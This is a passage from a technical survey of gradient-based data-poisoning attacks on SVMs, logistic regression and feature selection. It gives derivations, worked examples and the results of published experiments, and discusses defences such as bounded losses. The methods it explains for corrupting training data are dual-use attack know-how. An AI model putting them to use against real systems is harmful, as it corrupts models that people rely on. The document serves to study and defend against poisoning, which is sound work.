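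The longer form also requires $Q_{SS}$ to be invertible, which it may not be. With a linear kernel and $d$ features, the rank of $Q_{SS}$ is at most $d$, while an SVM can easily have $d+1$ margin points. The bordered matrix is often invertible even then. In *CAttackPoisoningSVM*, their code for the attack, Biggio and Demontis add $10^{-9}$ to the diagonal of the bordered matrix, then invert it to solve the system.

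A more substantial restriction is the fixed weight $\alpha_c$. It really is fixed when the poisoning point is an error point, since its weight is then at the ceiling $C$ and small moves leave it there. When the poisoning point is itself a margin point, its weight changes as it moves. It also has to satisfy a margin condition of its own, $f(x_c)=y_c$, in which $x_c$ appears explicitly. For a linear kernel, differentiating that condition with respect to feature $l$ gives

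$$w_l + x_c^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_{c,l}} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_{c,l}} = 0,$$

and the published gradient has no counterpart to the term $w_l$. *SVM Poisoning* does include the derivative of $\alpha_c$ in its first equations, but drops it again from the final matrix system.

The regularization constant $C$ also matters because $\alpha_c$ multiplies the whole gradient. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* notes that this weight on the poisoning point is larger when the model is weakly regularized, so a large $C$ gives the attacker larger gradients to follow.

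### Kernel forms

The poisoning point's features enter the gradient only through derivatives of kernel values, with $\partial Q_{ic}/\partial x_c = y_i y_c\,\partial K_{ic}/\partial x_c$. To adapt the attack to a different kernel, the attacker replaces only the expression for $\partial K_{ic}/\partial x_c$.

| Kernel | $K_{ic}$ | $\partial K_{ic}/\partial x_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x_i^\top x_c$ | $x_i$ |
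| Polynomial, degree $h$ | $(x_i^\top x_c + a)^h$ | $h\,(x_i^\top x_c+a)^{h-1}x_i$ |
| RBF | $\exp(-\tfrac\gamma2\lVert x_i-x_c\rVert^2)$ | $\gamma K_{ic}\,(x_i-x_c)$ |

In the 2012 paper, all three derivatives have an extra factor $t$, the step size, because they are taken with respect to the step's direction instead of the point's position. The factor makes no difference once the attacker rescales the gradient to length one, and the 2014 chapter leaves it out. The chapter also defines the RBF kernel without the ½, which turns $\gamma$ into $2\gamma$ in the last row.

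The attacker takes these derivatives with respect to an actual input, which avoids the feature-space obstacle of the centroid attack. The method works for any differentiable kernel.

For the linear kernel, the direct part of the gradient equals $\alpha_c$ times the difference between two sums over validation examples with positive loss: the sum of those in the attacked class minus the sum of those in the attacking class. The poisoning point therefore tends to move towards attacked-class examples that the SVM already misclassifies or places inside the margin. With the RBF kernel, each example's effect on the gradient also decreases with distance, so the gradient is almost zero when the poisoning point is far from all the data.

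### A worked example

This example reuses the three training points from the incremental example and adds a second feature that is zero for all of them. The positives are at $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0)$, and the negative is at $(-1,0)$. With a linear kernel and $C=1$, the clean SVM is $f(x) = (4x_1+1)/3$, and its boundary is the vertical line $x_1=-0.25$. The attacker clones the positive at $(0.5,0)$, labels the copy negative, and may move it up to $(0.5,q)$. The validation set is a single positive point at $(1,2)$.

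For $0\le q<1.22$ the solution is

$$w=(1,-q),\qquad b=0.$$

This solution satisfies the KKT conditions. The points at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ have $y_if(x_i)=1$ and are margin points, each with weight 0.5. The positive point at $(0.5,0)$ has $y_if(x_i)=0.5$ and is an error point with weight 1. The poisoning point has $y_cf(x_c)=q^2-0.5$, which is below 1 as long as $q<\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$, so it is also an error point with weight 1. The positive weights and the negative weights both sum to 1.5, and $\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i=(1,-q)$.

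The boundary is now the line $x_1 = q x_2$, which tilts further as $q$ grows. At the validation point, $f(1,2)=1-2q$, so the hinge loss is $2q$ and the SVM misclassifies the point once $q$ passes 0.5. All three clean training points remain correctly classified because they lie on the horizontal axis, where the tilt has no effect. An owner who checked the model only on these points would see no new errors.

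The gradient formula should give a slope of 2 in the vertical direction. The matrix $Q_{SS}$ for the two margin points consists entirely of ones and has no inverse, so the longer form breaks down on this example. The bordered matrix has determinant $-4$, and the system

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&1&-1\\1&1&1\\-1&1&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial b\\ \partial\alpha_1\\ \partial\alpha_3\end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix}0\\ \partial Q_{1c}\\ \partial Q_{3c}\end{bmatrix}$$

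has a unique solution for each direction of movement, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_3$ are the weights of the points at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$.

- **Vertical move.** Both margin points have a zero second feature, so $\partial Q_{1c}=\partial Q_{3c}=0$ and nothing readjusts. Only the direct term remains. It is $\partial g_k/\partial q=-2$, which gives $\partial L/\partial q=+2$.
- **Horizontal move.** Here $\partial Q_{1c}=\partial Q_{3c}=-1$, and the solution is $\partial\alpha_1=\partial\alpha_3=0.5$ with $\partial b=0$. The direct effect on $g_k$ is $-1$ and the readjustment contributes $+1$, so the slope is zero.

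The gradient is therefore $(0,2)$, which matches the loss $2q$. Without the minus sign it would be $(0,-2)$, and the attacker would move the point down, where it does no damage. The horizontal component is zero because the clean margin points fully compensate for a sideways move. They cannot compensate for a vertical move because the clean data do not vary in that direction.

At $q=1.22$ the poisoning point reaches its own margin and stops being an error point. From there to $q=2.12$ it is a margin point with weight $1.5/q^2$, and the solution is $w=(1,-1.5/q)$ with $b=0$. The validation loss is $3/q$, which falls as $q$ grows because the SVM now separates the poisoning point from the positives, and this requires less tilt when the point is higher.

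| Height $q$ of the poisoning point | Its dual weight | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.22 | 1 | 2.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 6.0 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The true slope between 1.22 and 2.12 is $-3/q^2$, but an attacker who kept using the formula with $\alpha_c$ held at its current value would get $+3/q^2$. The best position in this example is the point where the formula stops being valid.

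### The algorithm

The attack repeats the same few operations for each poisoning point.

1. Train the SVM on the clean data. Clone a point of the attacked class and flip its label.
2. Add the point to the training set and compute the new solution with incremental SVM updates.
3. Compute the gradient on the validation set and rescale it to a vector $u$ of length one.
4. Move the point from $x_c$ to $x_c + t u$, where $t$ is a small constant.
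5. Stop if the validation loss rose by less than a set threshold. Otherwise return to step 2.

Biggio and colleagues took many tiny steps instead of searching along the chosen direction for the best step length, as gradient methods commonly do. They called their method "arguably a crude algorithmic procedure", but a search would need a new SVM solution at every trial position, and large steps make the incremental update slow. The gradient is also reliable only while every training point keeps its role as a margin support vector, error support vector or reserve point, and it is hard to determine how large a step can be before a role changes.

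In the worked example, a run with $t=0.1$ that starts at $q=0.1$ gains 0.2 in loss at every step until it reaches $q=1.2$ and a loss of 2.40. The next step overshoots the peak and lands at $q=1.3$, where the loss is 2.31. The stopping rule ends the run because the loss fell, but the algorithm as printed returns this last point instead of the slightly better one before it. A run that starts at exactly $q=0$ would not move, because the single validation point then lies on the margin and has zero loss. With hundreds of validation points, one point on the margin hardly matters.

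The search can also stall if the poisoning point becomes a reserve point, because $\alpha_c$ is then zero and so is the gradient. More validation data would not fix this. In the example, a negative point at $(-2,0)$ would be a reserve point from the start. The algorithm stops because a zero gradient does not show which direction would make the point affect the SVM again. The code by Biggio and Demontis explicitly returns a zero gradient when $\alpha_c$ is zero.

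The attack starts from a copy of an attacked-class point with its label flipped, because such a point lies on the wrong side of the boundary for its new label and so normally starts with a positive weight. Biggio and colleagues warn that a point that starts too close to the attacking class's region may enter the reserve group during the ascent.

They also limit how far the point may travel, on the grounds that the loss surface is unbounded for the linear kernel, among others. Strictly speaking, the loss cannot grow for ever. With $w=0$ and $b=0$ every example has a slack of 1, and the training objective is $C(n+1)$ for $n$ clean points and one poisoning point. The optimum can be no worse, so

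$$\lVert w\rVert \le \sqrt{2C(n+1)}$$

wherever the poisoning point lies. The bias is bounded as well if the clean data contain both classes, and the loss on a fixed validation set therefore has a ceiling. It may still creep upwards as the point moves away, however, which leaves the search without a natural place to stop.

### Two Gaussian classes

The first experiment uses two features so that the whole loss surface can be plotted. Each class follows a Gaussian distribution, centred at $(-1.5,0)$ for the negatives and $(1.5,0)$ for the positives, with variance 0.6 in each direction. The training set has 25 points per class and the validation set has 500 per class. The attacker adds one negative point, which makes up 1/51, or about 2%, of the resulting training set.

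Biggio and colleagues trained an SVM for every position of the poisoning point on a grid between $-5$ and $5$, and plotted the validation loss and the classification error with the path of the gradient ascent over them. With the linear kernel, and the point confined to a box from $-4$ to $4$, the path ended in a corner of the box. With the RBF kernel, it ended at a local maximum inside the region, which was also the position with the highest classification error. The loss and error surfaces have similar shapes, which supports using the hinge loss as a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes.

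The damage was moderate. In the conference version by Biggio and colleagues, the colour scale for the classification error runs from 1% to about 6% for the linear kernel and from 2% to about 3.5% for the RBF kernel. The pictures show one training set and one starting point per kernel, so they illustrate that the ascent can find a good maximum, but not how often it does.

### Handwritten digits

The second experiment used three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. The features were the $28\times28=784$ pixel values of each image, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The SVM had a linear kernel and $C=1$. It trained on 100 randomly drawn images, and the attacker tuned the poisoning point on another 500. All the MNIST test images of the two digits served as a separate test set.

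In the runs shown in the paper, a single added image, just under 1% of the training set (1/101), raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting error already includes the effect of the clone with its flipped label, so the whole increase comes from changing its pixels. A random label flip alone raised the error much less.

The validation error was generally higher than the test error, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the smaller size of the validation set. The attacker also tuned the image on those 500 validation examples, which alone would make the damage look greater there than on fresh data.

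The finished images are blurred versions of the originals that have taken on features of the attacking class. The lower stroke of the 7 straightens and looks more like a 1, the bottom of the 9 becomes rounder like an 8, and the 4 acquires a ring of noise that resembles a 0. An image labelled "1" does more harm when it looks more like a 1, probably because the gradient moves it towards the 7s with positive loss, which are the 7s that most resemble 1s.

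In 2014 Biggio and colleagues added that each of the main results was the best of five runs of the ascent from different starting points. Another experiment in the 2012 paper gives a better idea of the typical effect. The attacker adds several points of the same class one after another, without restarts, and the results are averaged over several random training and validation sets. The error rises steadily as the share of poisoning points grows from 0 to 8%. According to the 2014 chapter, poisoning points must make up at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error.

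Restarts are a legitimate part of the attack if the attacker knows the training set, because the attacker can then try five starting points privately, measure the damage of each on the validation images, and inject only the best. The averaged runs therefore understate the damage such an attacker could do. We also cannot tell from the selected runs how many training sets are that vulnerable. Biggio and colleagues describe the variance between runs as quite high and attribute it to the small training and validation sets.

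### How far the small experiments carry

A training set of 100 images in 784 dimensions is especially easy to poison. The clean images span at most 100 of those dimensions, so they don't constrain the boundary in the rest. Similarly, in the worked example, the clean points lie along one axis and the attacker tilts the boundary along the other. The attack had a weaker effect in both experiments with two features, where 50 or more clean points constrained the boundary. One of these used the Gaussian classes. The other is in SecML's *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for the software library that contains Biggio and Demontis's code. The tutorial adds 20 poisoning points (17% of the resulting training set) to 100 clean ones, which lowers the test accuracy of an RBF SVM from 94% to 88%.

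High dimension also makes the assumption behind the gradient less likely to hold. Once the mislabelled image has moved some way from the one it was cloned from, a linear SVM with 784 features can often fit it along with everything else. The poisoning point may then be a margin point, for which the formula is inexact. This doesn't affect the measured errors, which come from an SVM trained on the poisoned data, but the search may have missed better positions.

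The size of the training set also matters because the weight of one point cannot exceed $C$, however many clean examples there are. If the classes overlap, a larger training set contains more error points, each with weight $C$, so a single poisoning point makes up a smaller share of the total weight. The result for one poisoning image in 101 therefore does not carry over to one in 10,000, and it does not show whether poisoning 1% of a large set would have the same effect as poisoning 1% of a small one. Later tests on larger data sets address that question.

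On some small data sets, adding a single poisoning point does not change the measured accuracy. A notebook for ART, another open-source library that implements the attack, adds one point to 68 two-feature examples from the Iris flower data. The boundary visibly shifts, but the accuracy stays at 74% on the training examples and 60% on the test examples. There are only ten test examples, so they cannot reveal a change in test accuracy smaller than ten percentage points.

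The attacker in the digit experiment also has unusual resources, with access to the exact 100 training images and 500 labelled images for validation. With these, one point can sometimes multiply the error several times, but the experiments don't measure how much harm remains if the attacker has only a substitute training set. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues considered it realistic to collect such a set, for instance by recording network packets, but left testing the attack with one to future work.

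### The 2014 chapter

The chapter also made the algorithm more practical. Instead of halting a point that strays too far, it uses a box constraint. If a step takes the point outside the box, the algorithm projects it back onto the boundary and continues, so the point can still slide along an edge towards a better position. The algorithm can enforce an application's other restrictions at the same stage. The chapter also allows full retraining at each step when the data set is small enough, which removes the need for an incremental solver. The authors published their code and data.

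The attack still added multiple points one at a time, optimizing each new point while the earlier ones stayed fixed. Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2012 that moving all the points together and choosing the initial clones more carefully would do more damage. The sequential results are therefore another lower bound on the damage possible.

As a defence, the chapter proposed replacing the hinge loss with a bounded loss, such as the ramp loss. The hinge loss keeps growing as a point gets further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a single mislabelled example can add a large amount to the training loss if the model doesn't fit it. A bounded loss levels off at a maximum, which limits how much an extreme point can add. However, training is then no longer convex and takes more computation.

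## 2015: one gradient formula for every convex learner

The 2012 SVM gradient relies on very little that is specific to SVMs. It comes from differentiating the optimality conditions, and in 2015 Mei and Zhu turned that step into a general method for convex learners, which they applied to SVMs, logistic regression and least squares. They also gave the attacker a different goal.

### Risk plus effort

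The 2012 attacker adds points and wants the model to make as many errors as possible. Mei and Zhu's attacker edits the existing data and wants the owner to end up with one particular wrong model, while changing the data as little as possible to avoid detection. Let $\mathcal{D}_0$ be the original training set and $\mathcal{D}$ the altered one. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\mathcal{D}}\ R_A(\theta_{\mathcal{D}}) + E_A(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_{\mathcal{D}}\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D},\theta),$$

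with $\mathcal{D}$ restricted to data sets the attacker is able to produce. The attacker risk $R_A$ measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and the attacker effort $E_A$ measures the size of the change to the data. For the two classifiers, they chose

$$R_A = \tfrac12\lVert w - w^\ast\rVert_2^2,\qquad E_A=\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lVert X-X_0\rVert_F^2,$$

where $w^\ast$ is the attacker's target weight vector, $X_0$ and $X$ hold the features before and after the attack, and the last norm is the sum of squared changes over all entries. The constant $\tau$ sets how much the attacker cares about effort.

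The idea comes from machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows how a student learns designs a lesson that leads the student to a chosen model. Zhu's web page *Machine Teaching* lists education and security as applications of the same mathematics, with the attacker as the teacher in the security case.

In a companion report, *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), Mei and Zhu call an attack attractive if it has a target model and repulsive if it only pushes the model away from its clean version. Maximising validation loss is closer to the repulsive kind. It fits the same framework if $R_A$ is minus the validation loss and the limits on the poisoning points replace the effort term. An attractive attack has the advantage that the attacker knows when to stop, because the risk cannot fall below zero.

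Editing existing data requires more access than adding to it. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues assumed that an attacker usually cannot reach a training database directly but may be able to contribute new examples. The fraction of poisoned rows is also a poor measure of this attack, since an attacker who may edit everything can make a tiny change to every row. Mei and Zhu also assume that the attacker fully knows the learning algorithm, which they call a strong assumption and a starting point.

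### The implicit gradient

Collect all the equations among the KKT conditions into one vector equation, $F(\mathcal{D},z)=0$. It contains the stationarity condition, the complementary slackness products $\nu_j g_j(\theta)=0$ and the equality constraints. The vector $z=(\theta,\nu,\mu)$ holds the trained parameters and the multipliers. Suppose the data change slightly and the owner retrains. The equation must still hold, so its total derivative is zero:

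$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mathcal{D}}+\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\frac{dz}{d\mathcal{D}}=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dz}{d\mathcal{D}}=-\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mathcal{D}}.$$

The rows of $dz/d\mathcal{D}$ that belong to $\theta$ are the implicit gradient. The implicit function theorem justifies the step if $F$ is continuously differentiable and the square Jacobian matrix $\partial F/\partial z$ is invertible at the current solution. The solution is then a smooth function of the data in some neighbourhood of the current data set, but the theorem does not give the size of that neighbourhood.

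The chain rule supplies the rest of the attacker's gradient,

$$\nabla_{\mathcal{D}}(R_A+E_A)=\left(\frac{d\theta}{d\mathcal{D}}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta R_A+\nabla_{\mathcal{D}}E_A.$$

The attacker takes a small step against this gradient, projects the result back onto the permitted data sets, retrains and repeats. (The update that Mei and Zhu print has a plus sign, which would increase the objective they want to minimise. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, print a minus.)

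If training has no constraints, $F$ is just the gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, and the Jacobian is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. For a single training point $x_c$,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dx_c}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}.$$

The mixed derivative on the right measures how moving $x_c$ changes the gradient of the training objective with respect to the parameters, and $H$ is the curvature of that objective, which includes all the other examples. In directions where the clean data hardly vary, $H$ is small, so the same change in the gradient moves the parameters further.

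The earlier example of least squares through the origin has one parameter, so we can check the formula by hand. With its ten clean points on $y=x$ and a poisoning point with response $-1$, the optimality condition is, up to a constant factor, $F = 10(w-1)+x_c(wx_c+1)=0$. Its derivatives are $\partial F/\partial w=10+x_c^2$ and $\partial F/\partial x_c=2wx_c+1$, which gives

$$\frac{dw}{dx_c}=-\frac{2wx_c+1}{10+x_c^2}.$$

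At $x_c=1$ the slope $w$ is 0.818 and this derivative is $-0.24$. Differentiating the explicit solution $w=(10-x_c)/(10+x_c^2)$ gives the same number. Most learners have no explicit solution, so the derivative has to come from implicit differentiation.

For logistic regression the formula applies without any reservation about kinks. This is a linear classifier that converts $f(x)$ into a probability with the function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ and has the smooth loss $\log(1+\exp(-y f(x)))$. Write $s_i=\sigma(y_if(x_i))$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. With a summed loss, the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2$ and the bias left out, the two ingredients are

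$$H=\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)\,x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I,\qquad \nabla_{x_i}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}=s_i(1-s_i)\,x_iw^\top-(1-s_i)\,y_iI.$$

The penalty makes $H$ invertible for any data. Both terms of the mixed derivative shrink towards zero as $s_i$ approaches 1, so moving a point that the model already classifies confidently has almost no effect. Such a point is the smooth counterpart of an SVM's reserve point.

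### The SVM as a special case

To recover the 2012 result, take $z=(b,\alpha_S)$, the bias and the dual weights of the margin points, and let $F$ contain the label constraint and the margin conditions:

$$F=\begin{bmatrix}\sum_j y_j\alpha_j\\ \sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j+y_ib-1,\ \ i\in S\end{bmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial z}=\begin{bmatrix}0&y_S^\top\\ y_S&Q_{SS}\end{bmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_c}=\alpha_c\begin{bmatrix}0\\ \partial Q_{Sc}/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}.$$

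The Jacobian is the bordered matrix, and the general formula reproduces the system that Biggio and colleagues solved.

The invertibility condition also explains why the gradient is valid only while no point changes group. In the full KKT system, the row for a product $\nu_jg_j$ contains the derivatives $\nu_j\nabla g_j$ and $g_j$. If a point sits on the border between two groups, both $\nu_j$ and $g_j$ are zero for one of its constraints, so the whole row is zero and the Jacobian has no inverse. In the worked SVM example, this happened at height 1.22, where the slope of the loss jumped from $+2$ to $-2$.

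Mei and Zhu's SVM gradient is cruder than the one from 2012. They differentiate $w=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i$ with every dual weight held fixed, which gives $\partial w/\partial x_i=\alpha_iy_i$ in each feature. The Jacobian becomes the identity matrix, so no matrix inversion is needed, but the formula ignores how the margin points readjust. In the worked example, moving the poisoning point sideways leaves $w$ unchanged, but the simplified formula predicts that the first weight falls by one unit per unit of movement.

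They report a proof that this SVM attack problem is convex, which would mean that gradient descent finds the best possible attack. The problem is convex when the dual weights are fixed, because $w$ is then linear in the features and the objective is quadratic. That argument does not extend to weights that change with the data.

### Wine and spam

Mei and Zhu tested the method on three invented attacks. The first targeted an SVM with $C=1$ trained on 1,600 wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score reduced to good or bad. The attacker wants it to look as if alcohol alone determined quality. To get a target $w^\ast$ for this goal, Mei and Zhu relabelled the wines by whether their alcohol content was above average and trained a second SVM on the new labels. The attacker may change the measurements of every wine but none of the quality labels.

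Gradient descent reduced the attacker risk to zero at an effort of 370. A naive attack, which moved each wine to the nearest position where the target model has zero hinge loss on it, also reached zero risk, but at an effort of 515. The naive attack changes the data more than necessary, since training can return $w^\ast$ even if some wines violate its margin. Gradient descent mostly changed the alcohol feature, which rose sharply for the good wines.

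The second attack was on logistic regression trained on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, most of them word frequencies. The attacker wants the filter to ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. The obvious method is to delete the word from every email. Mei and Zhu trained on such data to obtain $w^\ast$, so this baseline has zero risk by construction, at an effort of 390. The gradient attack also reached zero risk, at an effort of 232. It removed the word's correlation with spam by lowering the frequency of "credit" in spam and raising it in legitimate mail.

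The reductions in effort are 28% and 41%, but only relative to simple baselines. The effort values can't be compared between the two experiments, because the features have different scales and $\tau$ was 0.1 for the wines and 0.01 for the emails. They also don't correspond to a number of extra errors. The experiments measure how much effort an attacker with write access to the entire data set needs to install a chosen model, not how much damage a few added points can do.

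### A lake that stops warming

The third attack needs no gradient descent, and its solution depends heavily on the choice of effort function. The data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. An OLS line through the 101 points has a slope of about $-0.1$ days per year, which indicates a warming trend. The attacker wants to hide this trend by changing the recorded day counts so that the fitted slope is no longer negative.

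The OLS slope is linear in the responses. If the attacker adds $\delta_i$ days to year $t_i$, the slope becomes

$$\beta=-0.1+\sum_i a_i\delta_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{t_i-1950}{85{,}850},$$

where 85,850 is the sum of squared distances of the years from 1950. A change in 1900 or 2000 therefore has the most leverage and a change in 1950 has none. The attacker needs $\sum_i a_i\delta_i=0.1$ at the least effort.

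Suppose first that effort is the sum of squares, $\sum_i\delta_i^2$. Each further day added to the same year then takes more effort than the last, because the marginal effort is $2\delta_i$. At the optimum, the marginal effort per unit of slope, $2\delta_i/a_i$, must be equal for all years, because otherwise the attacker could save effort by shifting some of the change from one year to another. So $\delta_i$ is proportional to $a_i$, and every year except 1950 changes a little.

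If the attacker minimizes the sum of absolute values, $\sum_i|\delta_i|$, each extra day of change adds the same amount to the sum, however large the change already is. Changing year $i$ by one day moves the slope by $|a_i|$, so the attacker changes only the year with the largest $|a_i|$. The years 1900 and 2000 tie, and Mei and Zhu's solution alters 2000. The two attacks are as follows, with the slope taken as exactly $-0.1$.

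| | Squared effort | Absolute effort |
|---|---|---|
| Change to 1900 | $-5$ days | 0 |
| Change to 1950 | 0 | 0 |
| Change to 2000 | $+5$ days | $+172$ days |
| Years altered | 100 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 255 days | 172 days |
| Sum of squared changes | 859 | about 29,500 |

Both attacks produce a flat line. The first changes each year's count by at most five days and leaves the average over the period unchanged. The second would put 172 frozen days in the record for 2000 even if the lake had not frozen at all that year, and anyone who plotted the data would notice.

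As a defence, Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts check the data an attacker would most likely alter, which for the lake are the extreme years. This would expose an attacker who minimises absolute effort but would probably miss one who minimises squared effort. Mei and Zhu reject robust learning, as the term was then used, because it prepares the model for later corrupted inputs but assumes clean training data, and poisoning violates that assumption.

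### The same derivative in statistics

Statisticians had worked with a close relative of the implicit gradient for decades. Their question was how a fitted model would change if one observation counted slightly more. If training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples, and we add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to an example $z$ (now a feature vector with its label), the parameters move at the rate

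$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta).$$

In robust statistics, this is called the influence function. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into wider use in machine learning for finding the training examples responsible for a prediction. They credit Cook and Weisberg's work from the early 1980s.

Replacing $z$ with an altered example $z'$ amounts to moving a weight of $1/n$ from one to the other, so the parameters change by approximately

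$$-\frac1n H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta\ell(z',\theta)-\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta)\big).$$

When $z'$ differs from $z$ only by a tiny shift of the features, the difference of gradients becomes the mixed derivative times the shift, and the expression is again the implicit gradient. Koh and Liang state that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 and 2015 attacks, which were derived from the KKT conditions. The difference form also covers changes that have no derivative, such as a swapped word or a flipped label, though Koh and Liang did not test such attacks.

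Mei and Zhu's method requires data that vary continuously, so it does not cover label flips, which their companion report handles differently. The report's method scores each possible flip by how much it lowers the target model's loss on the altered data, then uses a greedy rule to choose flips within a budget. The rule guarantees at least 39% of the best achievable total reduction. The method does not train the learner, and Mei and Zhu warn that the learner may not reach the target model.

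### The cost of the Hessian

For a model with $p$ parameters, computing $H$ takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, and inverting it takes another $p^3$. With the 11 features of the wine data, this work is negligible. Koh and Liang's logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has 61 million entries. For a neural network with millions of parameters, the matrix is too large to handle.

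The attacker does not need the inverse itself. The gradient of the validation loss $\mathcal{W}$ with respect to a poisoning point is

$$-\big(H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{W}\big)^\top\,\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L},$$

and the vector in brackets is the same for every poisoning point. It is the solution $v$ of the linear system $Hv=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{W}$. The conjugate gradient method solves this system using only products of $H$ with a vector, each of which takes on the order of $np$ operations and never requires the full matrix. Koh and Liang also used a random approximation that looks at one training example per step. Ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results on 55,000 examples, so the procedure did not even have to visit every example.

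They checked the predictions by removing influential examples one at a time and retraining. For logistic regression, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a linear SVM that separates 1s from 7s, the formula considerably overestimated the effect. The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces and adds no second derivative, so $H$ contains only the penalty and leaves out how the other training examples limit the change. Mei and Zhu's SVM gradient makes the same simplification for error points, so the test is also evidence against relying on that shortcut. When they computed $H$ with a slightly rounded hinge but kept the SVM itself unchanged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95. The bordered matrix of 2012 needs no rounding because it explicitly includes the margin points' response.

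Koh and Liang then used the gradient to attack an image classifier. They took Inception, a large image network, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 images. This training is convex because it is logistic regression on the features that the frozen layers compute. The attacker picks one test image and alters a training image in 100 steps, retraining after each. The changes are so small that the altered image rounds to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 335 of those 591 (57%), altering one training image, 0.06% of the set, flipped the prediction. Altering two images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

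Each success involved a single chosen test image with its own altered training set, so the figures provide little evidence about availability attacks. They also depend on the frozen network, which magnified the invisible pixel changes. In its feature space, the altered images moved about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class, so a defender who inspected those features might notice the change. The attack worked by moving training images in a direction in which the training data vary little, as in the worked SVM example, and Koh and Liang expect it to become harder with more training data.

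### Other learners and non-convex training

The method soon reached topic models, which sort the words of a document collection into themes, in Mei and Zhu's *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2015), and recommender systems, in Li, Wang and colleagues' *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016). Alfeld and colleagues extended it to autoregressive models, which forecast a time series from its own recent values, so that one falsified quarterly profit enters the training data both as a response and as a feature of later quarters. (The earlier *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) alters the inputs to a model that is already fixed, despite its title.)

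One of the recommender methods that Li and colleagues attacked is not convex. It represents each user and item by a short vector and fits the user and item vectors in turn. Li and colleagues differentiate the first-order conditions at whatever solution training has reached, and hold the other vectors fixed when calculating how one responds. For neural networks, Koh and Liang add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ when it has negative eigenvalues, which makes the local approximation convex. On a small network with 2,616 parameters, the predicted and actual effects of removing an example still had a correlation of 0.86. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) cites a less encouraging later paper, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, by Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021). Back-gradient methods avoid the Hessian's inverse by differentiating backwards through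 the training steps.

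## 2015 to 2021: attacks on feature selection

Many data sets have far more features than their owners want to use. A spam filter may start with every word in its training mail, and a disease study with thousands of genes. Feature selection keeps a subset, which saves computation, makes the model easier to interpret and can make it more accurate. But if poisoned data lead the owner to drop a useful feature, every model later trained on the reduced data will lack that feature.

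Some attackers care more about which features are selected than about the model's error. Xiao and colleagues describe a spammer who wants a filter to leave out the words most common in the spammer's own messages, so that later spam gets through. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, imagine a drug company that wants a study to name an irrelevant factor as a cause of disease, because this would help sell a medicine.

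### How each penalty chooses

For feature $k$, let

$$c_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,x_{ik}.$$

This residual correlation is large when the feature could explain part of the model's remaining errors. If the squared error carries a factor of ½, the optimality conditions link $c_k$ to the weight $w_k$ as follows.

| Method | If $w_k\neq0$ | $w_k=0$ requires |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | $c_k=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_k)$ | $\lvert c_k\rvert\le\lambda$ |
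| Ridge | $c_k=\lambda w_k$ | $c_k=0$ |
| Elastic net | $c_k=\lambda\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(w_k)+\lambda(1-\rho)w_k$ | $\lvert c_k\rvert\le\lambda\rho$ |

LASSO therefore keeps a feature out of the model until its residual correlation reaches $\lambda$, and an attacker can add a useless feature by raising its correlation to that threshold. Ridge has no such threshold and gives almost every feature some weight, so the attacker has to change the ranking of the features instead.

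### The gradient

The attacker adds a point $x_c$ with a fixed label and maximises the learner's own objective on the $m$ clean points,

$$\mathcal W=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tfrac12\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

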